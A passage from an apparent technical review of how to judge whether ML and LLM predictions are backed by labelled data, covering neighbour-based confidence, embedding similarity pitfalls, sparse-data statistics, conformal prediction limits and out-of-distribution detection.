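|---|---|---|---|---|
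| Probability of the answer letter | 92.1% | 74% | 87.0% | 51% |
| Stated confidence | 95.3% | 35% | 85.7% | 16% |
| Schmaltz's method | 95.7% | 38% | 95.8% | 22% |

This is the most convincing result for the method, because the method kept its accuracy on the harder questions and still accepted nearly 1,200 of them. But the seven numbers don't encode a question's subject, so a chemistry question and a history question are neighbours if GPT-4o answered them with similar confidence. As with DBCal, the support consists of similar outputs, so the result does not show that anyone had tested GPT-4o on similar questions.

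Schmaltz also examined five accepted computer-science answers that differed from the official MMLU-Pro answers. In the four with the highest probabilities, GPT-4o was right and the official answer was wrong.

### Past questions as features

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, compare the questions themselves. They observe that nobody should deploy a language model without testing it on labelled questions, and that the test results can then help to judge new answers.

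One method splits the graded questions into a training set and a reference set. For each new question, it finds the 20 reference questions with the highest cosine similarity. It records how similar each one is and whether the model answered it correctly, plus the mean and standard deviation of both, giving 44 features. It combines these with existing measures of uncertainty to train a logistic regression or a random forest that predicts whether the new answer is right.

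One of those measures is the model's stated confidence in its answer. The others measure how much the meaning varies across 20 extra answers to the same question. If the pump assistant gives five different torque settings when asked repeatedly, its answers are probably unreliable.

Mbacke and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-4.1 on four sets of questions: CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning; Natural Questions, taken from Google searches; SciQ, from science exams; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. They used 4,326 to 10,000 questions from each. The next table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the three models.

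| Questions | Stated confidence | Stated confidence and neighbours | Best measure from repeated answers | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.689 | 0.699 | 0.662 | 0.740 |
| Natural Questions | 0.717 | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.775 |
| SciQ | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.691 | 0.876 |
| SimpleQA | 0.639 | 0.659 | 0.761 | 0.774 |

With all the features, the method had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Its average gain over the better of the two existing approaches was 0.032. It also had the highest AUROC on the three question sets tried with Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights, where the gains ranged from 0.004 to 0.034.

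Only part of this improvement comes from neighbours. The third column isolates their contribution by adding the neighbour features to stated confidence without the repeated answers. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.001 to +0.035 and averaged 0.015. On average, then, looking up 20 graded neighbours puts one or two more pairs in the right order for every hundred pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The lookup requires no extra answers, but the improvement is small. Mbacke and colleagues did not report a version with repeated answers and no neighbours, so it is unclear how much neighbours add to the full method.

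Neighbours were a poor substitute for repeated answers on SimpleQA, where the gap was about 0.10. A likely reason is that its facts are mostly unrelated, so a model that knows one obscure politician's birth date may not know another's.

Labelled data also helped correct the probabilities. The full method reduced the expected calibration error of GPT-4.1's stated confidence on SimpleQA from 0.325 to 0.040. However, in seven of the 12 combinations, rescaling the stated confidence with one fitted constant gave a lower calibration error than the version with neighbours.

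The test questions came from the same four collections as the reference questions, so these results don't show how well neighbours rank new kinds of questions.

### When one word decides the answer

Suppose the engineers have graded 20 questions about opening the pump's drain valve after it has cooled, and the assistant correctly answered each time that this was safe. A mechanic then asks about opening the valve *before* it has cooled. The new question shares nearly all its words with the old ones. If the assistant overlooks "before" and again answers that this is safe, all 20 neighbours will count as support for a dangerous mistake.

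Several studies from 2026 show that embeddings often miss such details. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a safeguard in a working system that was meant to detect when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning, by raising a warning if cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias made 56 changes that altered the meaning, such as replacing "must" with "should" or changing a quantity, and the safeguard caught none of them. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" still gave a similarity of 0.9608.

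*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports a similar result for answers. A language model replaced the correct fact in each answer with a false one and kept the rest of the wording. The true and false versions had an average similarity of 0.91 in a general-purpose encoder. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence was closer to its negation (0.98) than to a paraphrase (0.96).

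Better encoders may reduce the problem. When Frias compared reversed instructions with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two strongest of nine encoder set-ups separated the two with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, though the tests used only ten pairs of sentences per category. In ordinary use, a reversal changes one or two words while a paraphrase changes most of them, so the reversal usually looks more similar to the original. Frias tried to correct for this by combining cosine similarity with the share of words that the two sentences have in common. This rule was fitted on one set of sentences. Its average accuracy over the two classes was 75% on a second set, but only 53% on a third set from a separate writing session.

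The danger is greatest when a system reuses a stored answer. Frias found that one existing tool uses a threshold of 0.8 for this, and the two instructions about the study drug would easily pass it with the safeguard's encoder. A support check is at less risk because it uses only the neighbours' grades, not their answers. If a model can correctly say both when to withhold a drug and when to administer it, each question is good evidence about the other. The check fails when the detail that changes the answer also makes the question harder for the model.

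A more direct test is whether a model that answers a question correctly also tends to answer its neighbours correctly. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) tested this with the model Pythia on 48 questions. The nearest neighbour had the same grade, right or wrong, as the question itself 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was mostly because neighbours showed whether a question was arithmetic, and Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of the 24 factual ones right. Among the factual questions alone, the grades matched 83.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% by chance, a difference too small to distinguish from luck with only three wrong answers.

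Larger studies of routers, which choose which language model answers each question, have found similar results. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that grades on neighbouring questions were about as good as 11 other routers at predicting which models would answer correctly. All of these methods had trouble predicting the outcome for individual questions from embeddings. More complicated learning methods are therefore unlikely to help much if the embedding has lost the relevant detail.

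Local accuracy can also mislead when a question is of a new type. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) removed every question of the same type as the new one and examined the 100 nearest that remained. On average, between 73% and 92% of them came from a single other type, depending on the data and the encoder. The local accuracy would then mostly reflect the model's performance on a different task, yet it could look well founded because so many neighbours agree.

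In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) used ten language models' own graded answers to train them to predict how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. They measured how far each test question was from the training questions by the average distance between its embedding and the 100 nearest training embeddings. The trained confidence followed the model's actual accuracy on questions close to the training questions, but on more distant ones it followed how consistently the model chose the same answer.

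On medical topics left out of training, one model's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was far too confident on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test topics were closer to the training topics, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Labelled answers can therefore help identify a model's confident mistakes, but mainly on questions close to those already graded.

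## What sparse data does to every support score

The pump has only two sensors, so 1,000 validated readings cover the usual combinations well. Most real models have many more features, such as the 26 that describe a section of fuselage or the hundreds of numbers in a text embedding. The same number of examples is spread over a much larger space, so cells, kernels and neighbour searches all have too little data.

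### Empty cells

Suppose a network has ten features and an operator divides each into ten bins. The histogram has 10¹⁰ cells, and a million labelled examples can fill at most 0.01% of them.

New inputs may still land mostly in filled cells, because real data tends to concentrate in a few places. Let p be the probability that an input falls in a particular cell. The cell stays empty through m independent examples with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that a new input lands in an empty cell is

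w = Σ p (1 − p)ᵐ,

where the sum runs over all B cells. If the cells are equally likely, this is (1 − 1/B)ᵐ, or about e^(−m/B). With an average of three examples per cell, it comes to 5%.

For a given number of cells and examples, w can be larger when the cells are unequally likely than when they are equally likely. Suppose two cells have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and we draw 100 examples. The rare cell stays empty with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so w is about 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.37%. For two equally likely cells, w would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Lauer (1995) derived the formula for w for early language software in *How much is enough?*, but wrongly stated that equally likely cells are the worst case. Lauer relied partly on that claim to conclude that three to five examples per cell are generally enough.

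A valid bound comes from finding the largest value that a single term of the sum can take. The term p(1 − p)ᵐ is small for a very rare cell, because few inputs fall there, and small for a common cell, because it is almost never empty. It peaks at p = 1/(m + 1), where it is just below 1/(e m). Adding up B such terms gives

w ≤ B / (e m).

For the two cells, the bound is 0.74%, twice the actual value. Berend and Kontorovich (2011) proved the bound in *The Missing Mass Problem* and showed that equally likely cells are the worst case only up to about B + √(2B) examples, or 840 for B = 800 cells. Beyond that, the worst case is one common cell and B − 1 equally rare ones.

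| Average examples per cell | Chance of an empty cell if all are equally likely | Upper bound for any probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 3.7% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.37% |

Guaranteeing a chance of at most 5% therefore takes an average of more than seven examples per cell, not three.

Uneven probabilities can also help. With 10¹⁰ cells and a million examples, the bound is far above 100% and therefore useless. But if 98% of inputs fall in 100,000 of those cells, the chance that a new input falls in a cell with no examples is at most 2% + 100,000 / (e × 1,000,000), or 5.7%. Lauer suggests that unevenness may explain why some language systems worked with far less than one example per cell.

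Operators rarely know the cell probabilities, but they can estimate w with a method that grew out of Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate is

estimated w = number of cells containing exactly one example / m.

The share of examples that are alone in their cells estimates how often the next input will land in an empty cell, because each of those examples would have landed in an empty cell if it had come last. If 30 of the 1,000 pump readings are alone in their cells, about 3% of new readings should land in empty ones. According to Berend and Kontorovich, the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/m, or 0.1 percentage points here. The estimate relies on new readings coming from the same source as the old ones, so it can't predict the effect of a heatwave.

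The count in a nonempty cell can also be misleading. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) studies cells whose share of the examples is at most a quarter of their true probability. For example, a cell expected to hold four of the 1,000 readings will hold one or none about 9% of the time, so a low count may be due to chance.

### Neighbours that are not near

A nearest-neighbour search always finds examples, but they may be far away. Suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of them must have a thousandth of the volume, so with d features its side is 0.001^(1/d). The table shows this length and the number of points to expect in a cube with side 0.1.

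| Features | Side of a cube holding ten points | Points in a cube with side 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

With 20 features, the ten nearest neighbours come from a region that spans 71% of each feature's range. Shrinking that region to 10% of each range would take 10²¹ data points.

The last column also shows the problem with kernel density estimates. With two features, a kernel 0.1 wide gives a useful average over 100 points, but with 20 features it almost never reaches any point, so the estimated density is zero nearly everywhere. Widening the kernel to 0.71 brings in ten points but hides any gap narrower than the kernel. Bell-shaped kernels never reach zero, but far from the data the estimate depends mostly on the distance to the closest example. This may be one reason the density cutoffs for neural networks in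 the materials study, which typically used 15 to 25 features, all rounded to 1.00.

Distances also become more alike as features are added. For two random points in the unit cube, the average distance rises from 0.52 with two features to 12.9 with 1,000, while the standard deviation of the distance stays at about 0.24. With 1,000 features, the farthest of 10,000 points is less than 20% farther away than the nearest. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) cites a definition under which a search is unstable for a given ε if most points are within (1 + ε) times the nearest distance. Pestov, in *On the geometry of similarity search*, proved that under certain geometric assumptions the number of points this close grows exponentially with the dimension for most searches. Switching to another standard distance doesn't help much. Peng, Gui and Wu (2024), in *Interpreting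 the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, found the same problem with cosine distance, which is closely related to the usual measure for text embeddings.

When there are many features, a serious fault in one of them can barely change the total distance. Suppose one sensor reads ten standard deviations too high. With two independent standardised features, the typical distance to a known reading rises from about 2 to about 10. With 1,000 features, it rises from about 45 to about 46.

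Real data is usually less scattered than random points in a cube. If it forms clusters, a search can still find the right cluster even when the choice of nearest point within it is arbitrary. An input outside every cluster also has arbitrary neighbours, but its distance from all the clusters can be a useful warning. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that neighbours aren't necessarily random when distances are similar. In some of its simulations, a noisy point almost always had the correct nearest neighbour, even though the relative differences between distances shrank towards zero.

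### How much a neighbour count proves

Even neighbours that really are close prove little if there are only a few. If the network's true error rate near an input is p, it gets n independent neighbours all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no errors among 10 neighbours, the error rate could still be as high as 26%. With 50 neighbours the bound is 6%, and with 300 it is 1%. When there are some errors, the bound comes from the binomial probability of seeing that many or fewer. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives this bound for held-out data in general and notes that several researchers have found it surprisingly hard to beat.

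This puts the pump's three readings in the right order.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted correctly | 38 of 40 | 1 of 1 | none to count |
| Local accuracy | 95% | 100% | undefined |
| 95% lower bound on accuracy | 85% | 5% | 0% |

For A, the upper bound on the error rate is 15%. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality, which is simpler but looser, gives 24%.

Safety standards can require failure rates far lower than such counts can prove. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists a standard that allows one failure in 10,000 uses for the most critical parts that operate infrequently. Showing that a network meets this limit for one kind of input would take about 30,000 neighbours without an error.

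The bounds assume that the neighbours are independent and that the network is equally likely to fail on each of them. Forty readings from one afternoon may amount to far fewer than forty independent ones. The assumption that failure is equally likely becomes harder to defend as the neighbourhood grows.

### Few close neighbours or many distant ones

Suppose the pump's validated data includes the ten cold starts described at the beginning, all of which the network got wrong. For a new cold start, those ten are the nearest neighbours, and local accuracy is correctly zero. An operator who wants a larger sample might use the nearest 300 instead. If the other 290 include nine errors, local accuracy rises to 281/300, or 94%, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 9%. That bound is valid for the 300 readings as a group but far too low for the cold start.

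Besides the k nearest neighbours and a ball of fixed radius, *Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation with Structurally Constrained Data* (2026) describes a third kind of neighbourhood, which consists of all the examples in the same final branch of a decision tree. In this kind, both the number of examples and how far away they are can vary.

Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, calculated the cost of each choice for a conformal method that gives more weight to calibration examples near the new input. They bounded the gap between the promised and actual rate at which its intervals contain the true value. Leaving out constants, a logarithmic factor and a smaller term, the gap is at most

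h^β + 1 / √(n p h^d),

where h is the width of the neighbourhood, n the number of calibration examples, d the number of features and p the lowest density anywhere in the input region. The constant β describes how smoothly the errors vary between inputs. With β = 1, their distribution changes at most in proportion to distance.

The first term grows with h because distant examples may have different errors. The second shrinks because a wider neighbourhood contains more examples. With the best h, the gap falls in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + d)). For β = 1, halving the gap takes 16 times as much data with two features and about four million times as much with 20.

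The theorem requires p to be above zero, and its bound weakens as p shrinks. The bound is therefore weakest in sparse regions, where users need it most. If too little calibration data is nearby, the method accepts every possible answer, which an operator can treat as a warning.

### No guarantee at a single input

The smoothness assumption in that bound can't simply be dropped. Vovk proved that when exact inputs never repeat, as with continuous measurements, no useful method can guarantee, without assumptions about the data's distribution, that a 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every input.

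The reason is that a finite sample can miss a small exception. Suppose a second world differs from the real one only in a tiny region around a new input x, where the true values are completely different. If the region is small enough, the labelled data will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the data and the method's output will be the same in both worlds. Since the guarantee must hold in both, the interval at x has to allow for both sets of values. There is such a world for every possible value, so the interval has to allow for all of them.

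Vovk's theorem states that the set of accepted values for a predicted quantity is infinitely large with at least the promised probability. For a classifier, the set must include each class with at least that probability. A 95% guarantee for the pump would therefore require the set to include both "healthy" and "faulty" at least 90% of the time.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered a weaker guarantee, which requires 95% coverage only within groups that make up at least a certain share of the population, such as 10%. If it must hold for every such group, no method can do much better than giving everyone ordinary 99.5% intervals, which are usually too wide to be useful. Those intervals meet the guarantee because they are wrong for at most 0.5% of the population, so even a group that makes up 10% of the population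 and contains all the mistakes has an error rate of at most 5%.

The operator of a support check wants to know the probability that the network is right. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a limit on how narrow valid intervals for the probability of any yes-or-no outcome can be. Suppose the network is right 96% of the time at every input, but nobody knows this in advance. A method that gives valid 95% intervals for that probability under any distribution must return intervals that average at least 40 percentage points in width. More data can't lower this minimum, even though the guarantee only has to hold on average over new inputs.

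The 85% lower bound for input A applies to the average accuracy over A's cell, so the network could still fail at A itself. Applying the bound to A assumes that accuracy is similar throughout the cell. The guarantee from Locus is also an average, taken over all inputs.

Repeated inputs partly solve this problem. If an exact combination of values has a positive probability, a method can use only past cases with that combination. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, with a fixed, finite set of possible inputs, intervals for the average outcome at each input can shrink towards zero width as data accumulates. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that such intervals can become narrow only if M, the number of distinct inputs needed to cover most of the probability, is much smaller than n². Their width is then at best proportional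 to M^(1/4) / n^(1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. M can be larger than n, so most of the possible inputs may never have occurred in the data. Here too, the intervals are valid only on average over new inputs.

### Learned features and adaptive cells

One remedy is to measure distance in fewer, more relevant directions. The clearest success so far is in chemistry, where using latent distance let researchers accept far more predictions within the error limit than using ordinary feature distance. However, measuring distance with a network's 1,000 activations helps only if they vary in far fewer than 1,000 independent ways. The impossibility theorem also applies to activations, since they are continuous.

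A learned representation also needs to be compared fairly with an untrained one. For satellite data, Benson and colleagues ranked held-out pixels by their average distance to the five nearest training pixels and measured how well the ranking matched the actual errors. They did this with their trained features and with an untrained random code of the same size and with equally few active features. If the random code performed just as well, the benefit would come from having few active features rather than from learning. They concluded overall that the method is not yet ready for practical use, which suggests that learned features don't solve the problem in general.

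Another option is to make cells larger where data is scarce. *Cascaded High Dimensional Histograms* (Goh and Rudin, 2015) does this with trees that split on only some of the features. In its burglary example, one cell contains all break-ins through a window of a home while the owner was out, which make up 20% of the total. The tree doesn't split this cell by whether the burglar forced, pried or opened the window, so the estimate gives each method an equal share of 6.7%. This keeps more data in each cell, but if one of the methods had never occurred, the estimate wouldn't show it.

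Lauer suggested using several levels of detail and moving to a coarser one whenever the finer one has too little data. For the pump, this might mean ignoring temperature if a cell has fewer than ten readings. The check would then count data from quiet pumps at ordinary temperatures as support for a hot, quiet reading, so the operator should see which level it used.

*LoBoost* (2026) gives two conditions under which tree-based cells work in the long run: each cell keeps gaining calibration examples, and the errors inside it become more alike. The first stops cells from shrinking too fast, and the second stops them from staying too broad. Neither condition can be checked at a single new input. The examples that set the error bound should be separate from those that shaped the cells, because a tree that groups together examples the model got right by luck makes its cells look more reliable than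 they are.

### Pooling similar cases

Operators can also define a few groups in advance and calibrate each separately. Vovk's example is a method with an error rate of 5% overall, but 10% for men and 0% for women. Calibrating by sex can guarantee an error rate of at most 5% for each. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for groups and for labels among the partial workarounds for the impossibility theorem.

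At the 95% level, Vovk's method can't rule out any answer for a group until that group has at least 19 calibration examples of its own. With ten cold starts, it would always return both "healthy" and "faulty". Merging the cold starts with other readings gives a definite answer, but the guarantee then covers the merged group as a whole and may fail for cold starts.

The groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues showed that a useful guarantee is possible for all balls that contain a large enough share of the population, provided there are many more examples than features. Their method uses the widest error margin from any such ball that contains the new input. Finding that margin efficiently was still an open problem. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) describes a related guarantee, which covers a case drawn at random from the new input's neighbourhood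 instead of the input itself.

Pooling all the data can work better than relying on scarce local data. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) found that a conformal method achieved 23.2% to 97.7% more value than methods based on nearest neighbours or clusters in a simulated resource-allocation problem. They also found that adjusting the error margin with a second model could make results worse when that model was noisy.

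### Rejecting poorly supported inputs

The simplest response to low support is to reject the prediction, but this helps only if poorly supported predictions are worse. De, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested this on thin metal domes in *A Hybrid Gaussian Process–Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework*. Their models predict the knockdown factor, the fraction of its theoretical buckling load that a real dome can carry. They held out 20% of the 582 laboratory tests in their data and divided those cases into five equal groups by distance to the nearest training examples, measured in six standardised features.

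The main model combines a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth trend, with boosted decision trees that correct what remains. Its overall error was 0.056, compared with an average knockdown factor of 0.56. In the sparsest fifth, most errors were between −0.10 and 0.05, well within the range of the other groups. A few errors in the tails were larger, including one near 0.30 and some between −0.15 and −0.20. De and colleagues link these to sparse regions or the edges of the data. Negative errors are the dangerous ones because the dome was weaker than predicted. A random forest had more errors between −0.15 and −0.05, and its two sparsest groups contributed more visibly to the tails.

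Rejecting the sparsest fifth would therefore have discarded mostly good predictions from the main model. But each group has only about 23 cases, and even 23 cases without a serious error would leave an upper bound of 12% on the rate of serious errors. The cases also come from a random split of one database, so they include no completely new kinds of design. De and colleagues also tested an ordinary neural network but did not break down its errors by sparsity.

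Lower error among the accepted predictions can also be misleading. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) ranked 156 pairs of chemical edits by how much relevant training data the model had. Keeping the best-supported 60% gave a mean squared error of 0.435, compared with 0.452 for keeping 60% at random. But predicting "no effect" for every pair in the same two sets gave 0.434 and 0.451, slightly better than the model both times. The best-supported pairs had smaller effects, which are easier to predict. Anyone testing a support check should therefore also run a naive model on the accepted cases.

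### Collecting labels where support is low

New labels are the only remedy that adds evidence, and collecting them directly from the sparse region takes fewer readings than random sampling. If 1% of pump readings are cold starts, random sampling takes about 30,000 readings to get 300 of them, while an engineer who deliberately starts cold pumps needs only 300. If the network gets all 300 right, its error rate on cold starts is at most 1% at 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble real cold starts.

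Targeted sampling makes the data unrepresentative of normal use. After the operator adds 300 cold starts to the original 1,000 readings, overall accuracy no longer estimates accuracy in normal use, and the Good–Turing estimate no longer applies. The operator has to keep a random sample for these estimates or weight each group by how often it occurs in practice.

Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that collecting more images can ever make a test set representative. Their stronger argument is that most image collections are not random samples. People choose images that are easy to find, and adding millions more from the same websites can leave the same gaps. They also argue that if there are 10²⁰ possible images, a billion examples are a negligible fraction. The fraction matters less than they imply, since a random sample of 300 without errors gives the same 1% bound on the error rate for a population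 of any size. They suggest that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its images change little from year to year.

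## How support checks differ from out-of-distribution detection

Many support scores also appear in research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The usual motivation is that networks tend to do well on data from the training distribution and worse on other data (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). Several safety authorities, including the European aviation regulator EASA, have stressed the need for monitoring for such inputs.

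Whether an input is out of distribution depends only on where it came from, while support for a prediction also depends on the network and on how much data someone has labelled. For the pump, a prediction can have or lack support whether its input is in or out of distribution.

| | Many validated readings nearby, mostly predicted correctly | Few validated readings nearby, or mostly predicted wrongly |
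|---|---|---|
| **Same distribution** | A pump running at normal load | A cold start or an emergency stop |
| **Different distribution** | A pump at a new site, with readings like those at the old one | A broken sensor that gives impossible values |

Suppose one reading in 10,000 comes from an emergency stop. Such readings are in-distribution, but there is about a 90% chance that the 1,000 validated readings include none of them. In that case, a perfect OOD detector would accept a reading from an emergency stop even though nobody has tested the network on anything similar.

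At the new site, the detector would flag every reading, including those the network handles correctly. The old validated readings are good evidence only if the same values indicate the same condition at both sites. If healthy bearings run hotter in the new pumps, the network may be wrong on readings that look ordinary. No check that uses only the inputs and the old labels can detect this.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

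Suppose a network receives 900 familiar inputs and gets 45 wrong, then receives 100 novel ones and gets 40 wrong. A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the 100 novel inputs. It catches 40 of the 85 errors and raises 60 false alarms. The next table compares it with a hypothetical support check that also flags 100 inputs.

| | Perfect novelty detector | Imaginary support check |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs flagged | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
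| Familiar inputs flagged | 0 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Errors caught | 40 of 85 | 60 of 85 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Error rate among accepted predictions | 5.0% | 2.8% |

The support check is poor at detecting novel inputs but catches more errors than the out-of-distribution detector. The numbers are invented, so the example illustrates only that ranking methods by how well they detect novelty can reverse their order when ranked by how well they detect errors.

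In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector on real networks, which was easy because they knew which images were familiar. They tested two types of network on three familiar image collections, each paired with nine unfamiliar sets, for 54 cases. The unfamiliar sets contained new classes, altered images or deliberate attacks.

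When images came from classes the network hadn't been trained on, the perfect out-of-distribution detector never rejected a correct prediction, since a network trained only on cats and dogs can't classify a frog correctly. But in most of these cases it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. On altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

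The share of errors that out-of-distribution detection catches depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a network gets 6% of familiar images wrong and every new-class image wrong. A perfect detector catches 94% of the errors if half of all images are from new classes, but only 14% if 1% are.

Guérin and colleagues also point out that "out of distribution" is often hard to define. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. There is no obvious step at which the photographs leave the training distribution. It is usually much clearer whether a prediction is wrong, so they recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch.

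Which monitors look best depends on whether they are tested on catching errors or on detecting novelty. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the activations of the training images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at novelty detection.

They also improved a simple version of this monitor by leaving out the training images the network misclassified. One network got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, but such images often have unusual activations and can make the box much larger. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision. Cheng and colleagues' pattern monitor also leaves out misclassified images.

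### One distance, two purposes

The two kinds of check can use the same calculation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) divide the activations in a network's penultimate layer by their length, so that every image becomes a point at distance one from the origin. The score is the distance from a new image to its kth-nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of familiar images. The method needs no examples of novel images.

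Their main measure is the share of novel images that the detector wrongly accepts at this threshold. Averaged over five foreign image sets, it was 29% for neighbour distance, 38% for the covariance-adjusted distance to the nearest class centre and 58% for a threshold on the softmax probability. Which of the two distances did better depended on the image set. The distance to class centres wrongly accepted 9% of house-number images, compared with 28% for neighbour distance, but it accepted 84% of photographs of places, compared with 48% for neighbour distance.

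Training the network to place images of the same class close together reduced the average share of novel images that the neighbour-distance detector accepted to 11%. The detector still accepted 39% of novel images from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 more closely.

The threshold also rejects the 5% of familiar images that are farthest from the training data. Rejecting these images is a false alarm in OOD detection, but a support check should flag them because few similar examples exist.

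To turn Sun and colleagues' detector into a support check, an operator would search validation images instead of training images and check whether the network classified the neighbours correctly. Without that second check, the detector will accept an image in the middle of a group that the network always gets wrong.

### An OOD score as a support test

*COMPASS* (Lahiry, Banday and colleagues, 2026) uses an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to check whether enough data supports its recommendations. The system is designed to help people choose settings for supercomputer jobs, such as the number of processors. A model trained on past jobs predicts the running time or power use of each suggested configuration.

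To check a suggestion, COMPASS finds the 20 most similar past jobs in the training data and averages their distances. It then computes

OOD score = share of validation jobs whose average distance is no larger.

A score above 0.99 gets the label "unsupported". For the rest, five separately trained models predict the result, and COMPASS ranks their disagreement against the disagreement on validation jobs. If either rank is above 0.95, the label is "caution". Otherwise it is "trusted".

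COMPASS also lists past jobs within a stricter distance limit as supporting evidence, so users can inspect the data behind a suggestion. But the number of supporting jobs does not affect the label, so a suggestion with an OOD score of 0.94 and no supporting jobs can still be labeled "trusted".

The explanations shown to users can be misleading too. In one example, COMPASS describes a configuration with a score of 0.91 as closer to the training data than many validation cases, but by the formula it is at least as far away as 91% of them. The same explanation mentions more than 380 similar jobs, although the default settings allow at most 20 to be listed.

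Lahiry and colleagues report that when they ran configurations labelled "trusted" on real hardware, the running times were within about 7% of the predictions. To know how much the label contributes, one would need to compare this error with the error for configurations labelled "caution" or "unsupported". The label depends only on the distances to validation jobs and the disagreement between models, not on the prediction errors for those jobs, so a suggestion will be labelled "trusted" even if all five models make the same mistake in a well-covered region.

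### When unfamiliar images have higher density

Bishop's pipeline check flagged inputs where the density of training data was low. The same check can be tried on photographs using deep generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training set, because many of them can also estimate the density at any image. In 2018, however, Nalisnick and colleagues found that these models often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Morningstar, Ham and colleagues review this finding and suggest that Bishop's approach may have worked because it used few features.

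An input can have a high probability density and still be unlike typical data. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, with independent coordinates that each have mean zero and standard deviation one. The density is highest at the origin, where it is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as high as at a distance of 10. Yet almost every random point lies about √100 = 10 from the origin, because there is so little volume near the centre. A check that flags only low densities would therefore accept the origin, even though it looks nothing like a typical point.

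Neighbour distances have the same problem here. Two random points are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, while the origin is about 10 from each, so the origin would seem better supported than any real example.

Researchers have proposed other explanations for the results on images, including that simple images get high densities and that the background dominates the calculation. One remedy divides the density by that of a second model that mainly captures the background. Another checks whether the density is typical, so it flags unusually high values as well as low ones. According to Morningstar and colleagues, an early version of this test worked on batches of inputs but became noticeably worse as the batch size fell to one.

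DoSE computes several summary statistics from a generative model and measures how common each value is in the training data. In the bell-curve example, one statistic could be the distance from the origin. A distance of zero would be extremely rare, so DoSE would flag the origin.

In 2020, DoSE did better than other methods that used no labels, but the problem remains. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) examines the 150 images that each method rated most unfamiliar when CIFAR-10 photographs were the familiar data and house numbers were the novel data. With plain density, all 150 were CIFAR-10 photographs, as were most of the 150 with the typicality test and with DoSE. With the paper's new test, which checks whether a model's internal values fit their expected distribution, most were house numbers.

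### Whether OOD detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that even a perfect density estimate would not solve OOD detection. The probability that an input is novel depends on

density among novel inputs / density among familiar inputs,

and a model of familiar data provides only the lower half of this ratio.

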